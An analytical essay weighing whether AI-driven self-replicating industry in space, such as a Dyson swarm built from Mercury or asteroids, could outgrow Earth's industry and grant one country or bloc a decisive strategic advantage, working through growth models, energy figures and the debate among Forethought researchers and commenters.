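# Whether industry in space could outweigh industry on Earth soon after transformative AI

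## What is being compared, and how far apart the two start

Industry in space today consists of satellites built on Earth, most of which relay data, photograph the ground or broadcast the time. Nobody runs a mine or a foundry off Earth. That could change if AI and robots become able to do all the work of building more machines. Production would then no longer depend on the supply of human workers, and a small stock of equipment on the Moon or an asteroid might build more equipment, which could build more in turn, with far more sunlight to draw on than Earth receives. The same machines could also multiply on Earth, where mines, ports and power stations already exist. Whether industry in space or on Earth would be larger in the years just after such AI arrives is an open question, and people ask it mainly because of what the answer might mean for political and military power.

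Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a short version of the worry. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that took control of the rest could in principle raise its output about a billionfold, if raw materials did not run short first, and would dwarf everyone who stayed at home. It might then hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. (The American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s is a familiar example of a large lead that fell short of one.)

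As Forethought acknowledges, the billionfold difference in energy would not necessarily make a country dominant. If a country with 60% of world output ended up with 60% of the solar system's resources, its relative position would be unchanged. Space would make it dominant only if the race were close to winner-takes-all, so that 60% of output could secure 90% or more of the resources. Otherwise, expanding into space would make permanent a lead the country had already won on Earth.

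### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do, cheaply enough to reshape the economy. One example would be a system that could design a steel mill, write its control software and direct the robots building it, for less than human engineers would cost. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and how quickly the physical economy follows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a fast case, in which AI systems doing research drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial expansion. AI and the physical economy can advance at different speeds, since software might improve within months, before the first new mine has its conveyor belts.

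The physical part is called the industrial explosion, meaning rapid compounding growth once machines can build more machines without human labour. Its pace is easiest to give as a doubling time, the time a stock of machines, power or output takes to double. National economies have doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history. A stock that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

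Self-replicating industry is industry whose machines can make more of themselves. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives an extreme example, a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. The world economy as a whole already replicates itself, with the help of several billion people, but no single factory does. A smaller system's closure measures how close it comes to replicating itself, as the share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make from local materials. A 100-tonne factory on the Moon with a closure of 96% would need 4 tonnes from Earth for each copy, so a launch fleet able to deliver 2,500 tonnes a year could support at most 625 copies a year. Growth off Earth eventually slows to the growth rate of shipments from Earth, unless closure is complete or the system can stockpile the missing parts or do without them.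 The seed is the first shipment, which contains the equipment that starts off-Earth industry.

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy spent on building it. A solar panel that takes 500 kilowatt-hours to make and yields 500 a year has a payback time of one year. An economy running on such panels could not double faster than about every eight months (0.69 of the payback time), even if it used all its power to make more panels. For panels in space, the energy used for launch counts too. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), SpaceX's Starship, a large reusable rocket in development, burns about 4,500 tonnes of oxygen and methane to lift 150 tonnes. If a little over a fifth of that propellant is methane, launching each kilogram takes about 330 megajoules of fuel. SpaceX's planned AI satellite, at the company's figure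 of 70 watts per kilogram, would need about eight weeks to generate as much energy as the launch fuel alone contained.

### Satellites, factories and swarms

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from running together three things that people call space industry.

Many satellites already collect solar power in orbit, and they are getting bigger. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released new-generation satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, as Wall reported in *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time* (2026). SpaceX's AI satellite, with a wingspan of 70 metres, would run 150 kilowatts of computing at peak and 120 on average. But satellites don't make more satellites, so the fleet grows only as fast as factories and launch sites on Earth can supply it. It can grow faster than Earth's economy for a while by taking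 a rising share of that economy's output, but not indefinitely.

In the strict sense, off-Earth industry means mining, manufacturing and energy capture with machines largely made in space. Such industry could grow by using its own output to expand, but none exists today. The closest anyone has come to asteroid mining is two sampling missions, Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which together returned well under a kilogram of rock and dust. Epoch AI makes the fair complaint that people who debate the far future have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult any particular technology would be to build.

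A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about who might come to control humanity's long-term course, describes it as simply solar panels in solar orbit, which need not encircle the Sun to produce many orders of magnitude more energy than all of Earth. The term doesn't specify who makes the collectors, but factories in space would have to make them for a swarm of any interesting size. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁰ watts. At 70 watts per kilogram, collecting that much would take about five million billion tonnes of satellites. A rocket fleet lifting a million tonnes a year, about four hundred times the present rate, would need five billion years to deliver them. Collectors a hundred times lighter would reduce that to fifty million years.

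So a total for "space" can mislead, because orbit could one day hold more generating capacity than the Earth's surface while every factory stayed on the ground. A blockade of a few launch sites would then stop all further growth in orbit.

### Why count watts

Measured in tonnes, the gap between industry in space and industry on Earth is enormous, although weight is a poor guide to capacity in space because good solar collectors are light. SpaceX has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, more than 80% of the world total, according to the share prospectus that Fortune (2026) summarised. The world's steelworks make nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year.

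The gap is much narrower for computing. Forethought's slow scenario, which assumes no transformative AI, puts about 4 gigawatts of data centres in orbit in 2031, against perhaps 100 gigawatts built on the ground by 2030, a factor of only 25. But data centres don't manufacture goods, and orbit could become an important place for computing long before anyone made anything there. Money is an even worse measure. The world's productive physical capital is worth around $400 trillion, but prices fall as things become abundant, and a factory on an asteroid that supplied only the factories that came after it would sell nothing and so have no market price.

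Measuring industry in watts avoids most of these problems. Every industrial process needs energy, a watt is the same on the Moon as on Earth, and the limits on growth, both on Earth and around the Sun, are limits on power. In a company video transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called power harnessed one of the most objective measures of a civilisation's progress. He was borrowing from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. But Musk has a commercial interest in space because his company sells rocket launches, and power favours space more than any other available measure does, because sunlight is abundant there.

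Power use doesn't measure the capacity to make chips and precision machinery. A mirror that melts lunar soil and a factory that etches processors may draw the same power but contribute very different amounts to further growth. A settlement with plenty of power but no means of making chips, bearings or motors is better thought of as a power station than as an industrial base. In Forethought's middle estimate for an orbital data centre, computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of the $35 billion that each gigawatt costs over five years, and all of that hardware comes from Earth. No country can currently make advanced semiconductors alone without a large loss of output, which suggests it would be hard for a young settlement of machines to do so.

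### The starting figures

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), which covers homes and cars as well as industry. This figure overstates usable power because fossil fuels made up 86% of the total and, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, about two-thirds of their energy escapes during combustion. Subtracting that loss leaves around 8 TW, a fairer figure to compare with the electricity from a solar panel.

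There is no good census of solar power in orbit. Garretson (2026), in *Space-Based Power*, puts Starlink's combined power at about 100 megawatts and that of the whole US Space Force at well under 1 megawatt. Garretson campaigns for solar power from space, and the Starlink figure is clearly rounded, but it is believable because it works out to about 10 kilowatts for each of the more than 10,000 active Starlinks that Scientific American counted in March 2026. Those were about two-thirds of all working satellites, so if the others carried as much power each, the total would be about 150 megawatts. By comparison, the International Space Station generates 0.2 megawatts, according to The Next Web.

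The figures for sunlight are much more certain. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre receives about 1,361 watts, according to SatNews' *Orbital vs. Terrestrial Solar* (2026). Earth intercepts that light over a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius, so it receives 174,000 TW. The same intensity over a whole sphere 150 million kilometres in radius gives the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth therefore receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output, in line with Musk's "half-billionth" and Forethought's looser "less than 1 billionth".

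| | Power | Doublings from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2026 | about 0.1 GW | |
| A round figure for orbit in the near future | 1 GW | 3.3 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 14.2 |
| Sunlight striking Earth | 174,000 TW | 13.2 |
| The Sun's total output | 380 trillion TW | 31.0 |

Measuring the gap in doublings makes it easy to convert into time. The world's 19 TW is 19,000 times the 1 GW in orbit, which is slightly more than fourteen doublings, since fourteen multiply a quantity by 16,384. That many doublings would take over four centuries at the historical pace of one every 30 years, about fourteen years at one a year, and little more than a year at one a month. Errors in the inputs have little effect on the number of doublings. Using 8 TW for the world instead of 19 removes about one, as would finding that orbit holds twice the power assumed.

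Off-Earth industry proper starts from whatever seed someone sends. A seed with 1 megawatt of power would be 24 doublings behind the present world economy, and one ten times larger would need just over three fewer. Earth's economy will also grow in the meantime. World energy use could double about thirteen times before it equalled all the sunlight that strikes the planet, though the practical ceiling is lower. If both sides doubled in step, with space starting from 1 gigawatt, space industry would reach the size of today's world economy at about the time Earth's energy use reached that sunlight limit, and would still be some thirteen doublings behind Earth.

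Some people, including a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, suspect that Earth has so much room to grow that somebody would gain a decisive advantage there before space mattered much. The essay itself argues that whoever first starts a self-expanding Dyson swarm could outgrow every economy on Earth within decades. Musk and others planning to build in orbit expect reusable rockets and near-constant sunlight to start moving heavy users of power off Earth within a few years, beginning with data centres.

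## The view that growth on Earth settles the matter first

Even if a Dyson swarm would someday generate far more power than all the power stations on Earth, space may not decide who ends up in charge, because a swarm takes time to build. If industry on Earth grew fast and unevenly enough in the meantime, one country or alliance might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone had more than a few factories in orbit, and could then build the swarm without hurrying.

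### The same machines would work on Earth

A short statement of this view appears in a comment under Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. A commenter with the username kokotajlod objected that Stone, who put great weight on a head start in building a Dyson swarm, was watching the wrong curve. (The username belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The profile links to a page under his full name.)

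Kokotajlo wrote that what matters is the growth of total economic might, of which a swarm would be only one part. Anyone whose machines can mine an asteroid and build copies of themselves from it presumably also has machines that can do the same on Earth. Every faction with that technology would race to expand its economy. He agreed with Stone that a one-year head start would be decisive. But he compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow for a century, and concluded that no capable faction would give a rival that head start.

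How much a year's delay matters depends on the doubling time. If two rivals' industries both double every year, the one that starts a year late stays at half the other's size, which is a handicap but hardly a defeat. If both double every month, the late starter is 4,096 times smaller. Kokotajlo's calculations elsewhere in the thread use a doubling time of one month, and at that speed he is plainly right that a year's delay is decisive.

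His argument is stronger than it appears in the comment, because self-expanding industry would probably start earlier on Earth than off it. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directing human labour, then machines that replicate without people, then manufacturing with atomic precision. The first phase needs workers and existing factories, so it can happen only on Earth. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, gives the example of superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

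Gaps in the supply chain are also easier to fill on Earth. A factory on Earth can order the parts it doesn't make from a nearby supplier, whereas one on the Moon has to wait for a rocket to deliver them. Robots good enough to run an unattended mine on an asteroid would probably already have worked in mines on Earth for some time, and industry in space would have to make up for every doubling that industry on Earth completed in that time.

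All this gives Earth an earlier start and a bigger base, but it doesn't show that growth on Earth would be as fast as growth in space, or could last as long. Machines on Earth need land, permits and neighbours who tolerate them, while machines on an asteroid would have no neighbours. Competition between countries would weaken some of these restraints. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, a podcast with the physicist Damon Binder, discusses why competition makes a policy of low growth unstable. If a government keeps robot factories out of its countryside, a rival that allows them may outgrow it.

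### How much room there is

Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, suspected in the same thread that somebody would win on Earth first, because Earth's economy could still grow by so many orders of magnitude. In that case, he added, it is unclear that the contest for the solar system matters much. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, and he gave no figures.

The raw figures give him some support. The sunlight striking Earth delivers roughly 9,000 times as much energy as the world now uses, a gap of about thirteen doublings, or nearly four orders of magnitude. The practical ceiling is lower, though better technology would also get more output from each watt. Whether three or four orders of magnitude is a lot depends on how much growth it takes to turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, and estimating that requires a model.

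### Why a larger economy might pull away

Davidson considered whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world in a Forethought essay in August 2025. Under ordinary growth, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be eight times the size in a century. But Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output and so still more workers. Some of them would do research, and better technology would make the economy double faster each time.

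He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant, the same for every country. The equation assumes that a country's growth rate is k times its current output, so a country twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), which is impossible, so the equation can only hold until some physical limit slows growth.

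Suppose the world consists of a leader with an output of 60 and a laggard with an output of 40, which neither trade nor share technology. If k is 0.0005, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

| Years from the start | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little seems to change for the first twenty years. By year 33 the slower-growing side accounts for less than 2% of total output, although its own output has nearly tripled.

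The laggard follows the same path as the leader, 16.7 years behind. At the start, that delay produces a 50% gap in output. If output later came to double every two years and stayed at that pace, the leader would be more than eight doublings ahead, or about 300 times larger. So the argument depends on very fast growth, and Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years before one country could end up with nearly everything.

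He thinks doublings within weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but notes that most economists expect no significant acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, reviews a range of forecasts. Most put AI's total addition to GDP between 1% and 45%, typically over about ten years, but they assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. For AI that could do every human task, the paper cites a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which output grows by 45% a year. Output would then double in a little under two years, which is just about fast enough.

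The model is also relevant to Davidson's guess about Earth. In the example, the leader reaches 90% of output after its economy doubles four times, and 99% after between seven and eight doublings, well within the thirteen that sunlight allows. A decisive lead may require much less than 99%. One argument in the Forethought podcast is that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. In the example, the leader's economy is twice the size of the laggard's after doubling once.

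### Trade and self-sufficiency

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single unit, so the relevant size is that of the whole bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and the other three-quarters continued to trade among themselves, they would grow faster than it did. Davidson concedes in the Forethought essay that a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. With that share, it could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, so it could insist on terms of trade that preserved its lead.

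He sees two ways to get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold as it industrialised, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If leading in AI multiplied American output relative to the rest of the world's by the same factor, the United States would have about 70% of world output. But Britain's rise from a tiny share to a small one over four centuries is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to more than two-thirds.

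The other way is an alliance. Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already above half, but his rough shares for the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%. The EU's share of world GDP also fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, by the Council of Economic Advisers' figures. A bare majority helps far less than a comfortable one, because under the same equation a bloc that starts with 51% needs between seven and eight doublings to reach 90% and just over eleven to reach 99%. It might hit the limits of growth on Earth first. The bloc could recruit more members. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, already includes Japan and Qatar.

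A related objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The equation treats output as a single good, but an economy needs roads, robots, solar panels and chips, and the knowledge of how to make them is spread across many countries. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have its majority of output, and it could avoid most of the damage by withdrawing gradually. He suggests that dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth.

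That is true only if growth is already extremely fast. Recovering from a threefold loss takes 1.6 doublings, which is seven weeks at one doubling a month but nineteen months at one a year. There is also little reason to expect both sides to lose equally. A leader without access to ASML could lose much more than a rival that had it.

### Copying

Davidson rightly finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Trade raises the size a leader needs, and dependence on suppliers makes breaking away harder, but a large enough bloc could cope with both. The spread of technology undermines the equation itself, which assumes that a country's growth rate depends only on its own output. If every discovery spread everywhere at once, both economies in the example would grow at the same rate, set by their combined output, and the split would stay at 60–40 however fast they grew.

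Catching up is also easier than leading. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. The Forethought essay gives more recent examples from AI. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against computing used, which made similar systems much easier to build, and the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied American training techniques and improved on them. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any AI a company sells access to, and take apart any robots it sells to learn how they work.

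A country that led in AI would have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. If that country were the United States, competing American companies would make more money by putting their AI to work abroad, for instance by guiding German workers as they built robots with German machines. Most of the first self-replicating robots would then be outside the United States, and they would build the next generation there. The US government could forbid such deals, but that would make Americans poorer and send customers to Chinese AI companies.

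Davidson thinks a large and well-coordinated effort might still hold the technology back. He considers it most likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, but he also mentions a small group that had seized power in a coup as another possibility. The United States has since applied similar controls to AI companies as well as chips. Semafor reported that concern over Chinese access led the White House to impose export limits on Anthropic.

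Kokotajlo has long thought that copying would be too slow to matter. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) challenged the common belief that a gradual takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which trade and theft spread growth among many factions, and coalitions kept the frontrunner in check. He later concluded that his original argument contained a big mistake, and wrote a *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He argues there that nobody gained such an advantage in the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had a whole economy to steal from and decades in which to do it. In an AI takeoff, one company could hoard its ideas, and its rivals would have a few years or even months to steal them. He also notes that a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up revenue and may lose to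 competitors that do.

Whether imitators can keep up with the leader depends largely on what AI they have. If human engineers needed two years to copy a machine, they would be too late to catch up with an industry that doubled every month, but only a factor of four behind one that doubled every year. Imitators with capable AI of their own would copy faster. They would be worst off if their AI were several months out of date when each month mattered most, and in that case Kokotajlo's view looks stronger than Davidson's.

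### Allies who might be next

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent that some of its members could follow against the others. In Davidson's example, 100 people each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could together outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no such bloc form.

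In the Forethought essay he replies that some people would take the risk, that AI might help members make promises they couldn't break, and that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together. He adds that a single country would avoid the problem because its government could stop any faction from splitting off. He finds the arguments about ideology and government most persuasive. But the argument about government doesn't apply to an alliance, and only an alliance has half of world output today. Its members would have to trust one another when betrayal was most profitable.

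### What has to hold on Earth

A lead on Earth can settle the matter only if growth there lasts as long as the leader needs. If heat, land or materials stopped growth after the leader's third doubling, a leader that began with 60% would have 83%, but one that began with 51% would have only 57%. Politics could also stop growth, since governments might agree to limit it or voters might refuse to live among the factories. Slower growth would also give rivals more time to copy.

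One actor must also get far ahead of the others before growth ends, and it isn't obvious which one would. The country that leads in AI may not lead in industry. The Forethought podcast discusses the possibility that authoritarian governments, with a structural advantage in building quickly, could lose the race to advanced AI but still come to dominate industry. In another episode, released in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

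Davidson expects that even a leader with a large advantage would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and that others would then catch up unless it had used its advantage to take resources in space. If two evenly matched blocs both doubled in size every year until they reached the planet's limits, neither would have won, and the one that had already begun building in space would still have room to grow.

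## The view that a Dyson swarm would overtake Earth within decades

If nobody has won by the time growth on Earth runs out, the contest moves to space. Jordan Stone, whose essay Kokotajlo and Davidson commented on, thinks one actor could then win within decades by building a Dyson swarm, and that it might not need to be the strongest power on Earth to do so. Forethought lists him as a visiting scholar who previously researched astrobiology at Imperial College London.

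Stone describes three stages at which someone might take control of humanity's long-term course. An actor could first gain control of Earth, either through the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If no one did, an actor could gain control of the solar system with a Dyson swarm. If several powers still shared the Sun after that, they would compete for the galaxy, and whoever reached other stars first would have the advantage. Stone puts about 70% of the weight on Earth, 30% on the solar system and almost none on the galaxy. The owner of even a primitive swarm could stop rivals from leaving, for instance by blocking the laser beam that pushed their spacecraft, and a spacecraft without a laser to push it would need roughly a century to reach the nearest star system.

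So Stone agrees with Davidson that the matter is more likely to be settled on Earth. They disagree about how much would remain undecided afterwards, and Stone told Davidson he could accept that the solar system might not matter very much.

Stone expects construction of a swarm to start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives, and to take between 20 and 60 years. A full swarm would then be finished between 2055 and 2120. When Kokotajlo asked where the 20 and the 60 came from, Stone conceded that he had not justified them, and he asked readers to treat the range as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject. He had rebuilt an older model and varied its assumptions, but he didn't want to publish the results yet, partly because he worried it might be dangerous to show that swarms were easier to build than people thought.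 The public case therefore depends largely on the older model.

### Taking Mercury apart

That model comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe with room for so many. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to show that a civilisation could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with about six hours of a star's energy output. They included the swarm as a way to collect that energy. They treated AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia" rather than forecasting the 2030s, and their timeline starts only when machines can do every task without people.

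They chose Mercury for its metal and its closeness to the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is more than enough for the mirrors that would make up most of the swarm and focus sunlight on generators. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same plan, Armstrong described taking a planet apart as the conservative assumption, compared with assuming materials so good that this would be unnecessary.

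The swarm grows through a loop. Machines on Mercury dig up rock, and electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers throw it into space. Factories in space turn the rock into collectors, which beam back power for more digging and launching. Armstrong and Sandberg start the loop with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that a third of the sunlight striking a collector arrives as useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching, and that a collector takes five years to build and move into orbit after its material leaves Mercury.

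Their figures are easy to follow for a single square metre. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts to it, of which 3,000 become useful power and 300 go to the mass drivers. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so the square metre can launch roughly a tonne a year. If the machines leave unsuitable rock on the ground, that is enough for about 270 square metres of new collector. Writing A(t) for the total area after t years, and A′(t) for the area added per year, the loop is approximately

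A′(t) = 270 × A(t − 5)

The area added in a given year depends on the area working five years earlier, so nothing joins the swarm for the first five years. The swarm then grows in jumps that gradually smooth out into exponential growth, doubling about every seven and a half months. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days. The last collectors start work five years later, which fits the roughly 36 years that Stone quotes.

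Nearly all the material leaves Mercury in the last four years because the swarm grows exponentially. Its mass doubles a little over six times in those years, so only about 1% of the material has been launched when they begin. For the first 25 years, the only visible change to Mercury would be some mines.

### How fast the loop could really run

The five-year build time is a delay, and once growth is steady the swarm becomes about 250 times larger every five years. Stone wrote in the discussion that the build time is "essentially the doubling time", but growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which would take 275 years at five years each. Stone is right, though, that the result is very sensitive to the build time. With a delay of one year instead of five, the same equation gives a complete swarm in under ten years.

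Kokotajlo argued that even Stone's lower bound of 20 years was too cautious. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a colony of a billion kilograms would have to double between 46 and 47 times to match it. At one doubling a month, that would take about four years. He noted that he was ignoring constraints such as getting rid of heat.

The arithmetic is correct. A seed of a billion kilograms, or a million tonnes, would take about four centuries to launch at the present rate, but starting with a thousand tonnes instead would add only ten months of growth. The hard part to justify is the monthly doubling, for which Kokotajlo offered no derivation. Stone replied that it might be possible to turn asteroid rock into collectors in days or weeks, and that something else would probably limit the growth rate, perhaps a rare material needed for onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters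 use as propellant.

Launch energy would not rule out a monthly doubling, since on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures a collector takes less than two days to generate the energy needed to launch its replacement. But they model only the growth in collectors, and treat mines, mass drivers and factories as available whenever required, with no resources spent on building them. Stone also points out this omission. In practice, the machinery would have to make more machinery as well as more collectors, and the whole system could double no faster than its slowest essential part. Studies of lunar and asteroid factories try to estimate this limit.

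A slower model gives some idea of how much such details matter. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a swarm built from Mars, with a continuing supply of new mass drivers. If at least half the swarm's power goes into further construction, it eventually matches the world's 2019 energy consumption. Construction might begin in the late 2030s and provide useful power to Earth by 2090, about half a century later. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass that amount of power in about ten years. Part of the difference is that sunlight is about fifteen times weaker at Mars than at Mercury.

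Neither model makes definite assumptions about what AI can do. Epoch AI classes Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as exploratory engineering, which means working out whether known physics allows a technology and whether there is a plausible path to it. Such work can be far-sighted, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But it is better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when it will arrive. Damon Binder's study of solar power is the only public example Epoch AI could find that adds explicit assumptions about AI, and it concerns energy production after human-level AI, not the dismantling of planets.

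### Mercury would melt

A more serious problem late in the process is heat. By then a sizeable fraction of the Sun's output would be arriving at Mercury, which is smaller than some moons, and any energy that didn't leave with the launched rock would heat the planet. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculated that Mercury would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate away the Sun's entire output, using the rule that a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Mercury's rocks melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

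Mining would therefore have to stop accelerating after about two decades. Removing the planet would take about another fifty years if the launch machinery could somehow work at 4,000 kelvin and as much energy went into lifting rock as into heating the ground. At 1,000 kelvin, it would take more than 13,000 years. Mercury could not absorb the heat either, because at full power the whole planet, including its core, would melt within hours.

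Mining asteroids could avoid this problem. They are spread out, so they shed heat more easily, and their gravity is so weak that lifting material takes almost no energy. Stone prefers them and doubts that anyone will take Mercury apart. But sunlight in the main belt is much weaker, and the belt contains less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so a complete swarm built from it would need far thinner collectors. That may be achievable. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

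### Overtaking Earth takes far fewer doublings

Most of this dispute concerns the last stretch of a very long process. An actor could have more power than everyone on Earth with far less than a complete swarm. These are the points at which Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass some familiar quantities, with the years calculated from the equation above.

| | Useful power | Doublings from the start | Year |
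|---|---|---|---|
| First panels on Mercury | 3 GW | 0 | 0 |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 12.6 | about 10 |
| All sunlight striking Earth | 174,000 TW | 25.8 | about 18 |
| Complete swarm | 127 trillion TW | 55.2 | about 36 |

Fewer than a quarter of the doublings are enough to match the present world economy, and fewer than half exceed anything that sunlight could ever support on Earth. Stone makes a similar point from the other end. A thousandth of a swarm, he writes, would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, and someone who had built that much would be at least 80% of the way to finishing. (His multiple looks low. At one-third efficiency, a thousandth of the Sun's output is nearly seven billion times the world's current energy supply.)

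This weakens several of the objections. At a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, Mercury could radiate about four million terawatts, over 200,000 times what the world now uses, so the heat limit would prevent a full swarm but wouldn't stop industry in space from overtaking Earth's. A shortage of argon or some rare metal would also come too late to keep Earth ahead if it halted growth only after thirty doublings. Nothing would have to be launched from Mercury at first because, as thequantummilkman points out, panels could first spread across its surface. About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight fall on the planet, nearly as much as on Earth, and panels on the ground could collect a good part of it.

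With a monthly doubling, the early milestones would come quickly. If Kokotajlo's million-tonne colony generated 70 watts per kilogram, the figure SpaceX gives for its planned AI satellite, it would start with 70 gigawatts and pass 19 terawatts in about eight months. If only a tenth of its mass generated power at that rate, it would take three or four months longer.

The omission of factories matters at least as much at this smaller scale, because a young industry would depend most on parts from Earth during its first dozen doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg's model is least informative about those years, and its first decade is better read as a calculation about sunlight and launch energy than as a construction schedule. Earth's power use would also grow in the meantime, so the target would be well above 19 terawatts by year ten.

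### What it would cost to catch up

Stone argues that the first mover would win because rivals would soon be unable to afford to catch up. By his calculation, the leader's collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years of growth, and about 150 times after five. A rival who started four years late would have to send about 80 times as much equipment as the leader first sent to draw level. If the leader had spent $500 million, a sum Stone picked at random, the rival would have to spend $40 billion.

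That is a lot of money for a space project but not for a large state, and it would be even less of a burden if Earth's economy were booming. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and Binder gave a similar figure on a Forethought podcast. A rival whose economy doubled every year would be sixteen times richer after four years. Spending $40 billion would then take the same share of its economy as spending $2.5 billion at the start, so being late would have made the entry price five times higher in real terms, which would be unwelcome but affordable.

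Delay matters because industry in space would grow faster than industry on Earth. If both doubled at the same rate, a rival could wait four years and still catch up by spending the same share of its income as it would have needed at the start. But if the swarm doubled every month while industry on Earth doubled every year, the leader would have finished the swarm within those four years. Stone's factor of 80 implies a doubling time of between seven and eight months, in line with Armstrong and Sandberg's model. His own guess that robots could build collectors in days or weeks would make his case much stronger than the example he chose.

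He also answers the point about money by arguing that $40 billion worth of collectors might take so long to manufacture and launch that the rival could never catch up. If the leader's seed weighed 1,000 tonnes, the rival's would weigh 80,000, which would take 32 years to launch at the present world rate. The amount needed would also grow during any delay, so a rival that spent two years building rockets would then need nine times as much equipment as when it began.

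This argument works well against a latecomer with no launch industry, but is much weaker against one that already has a large fleet, since rockets able to lift a million tonnes a year would deliver the 80,000 tonnes in a month. A booming economy could build such a fleet, and might well have done so for other reasons, such as putting data centres in orbit. The rival's equipment would also be four years newer. If it doubled every five months and the leader's every seven and a half, a rival that sent only as much as the leader originally did would catch up in about eight years, unless the leader upgraded too.

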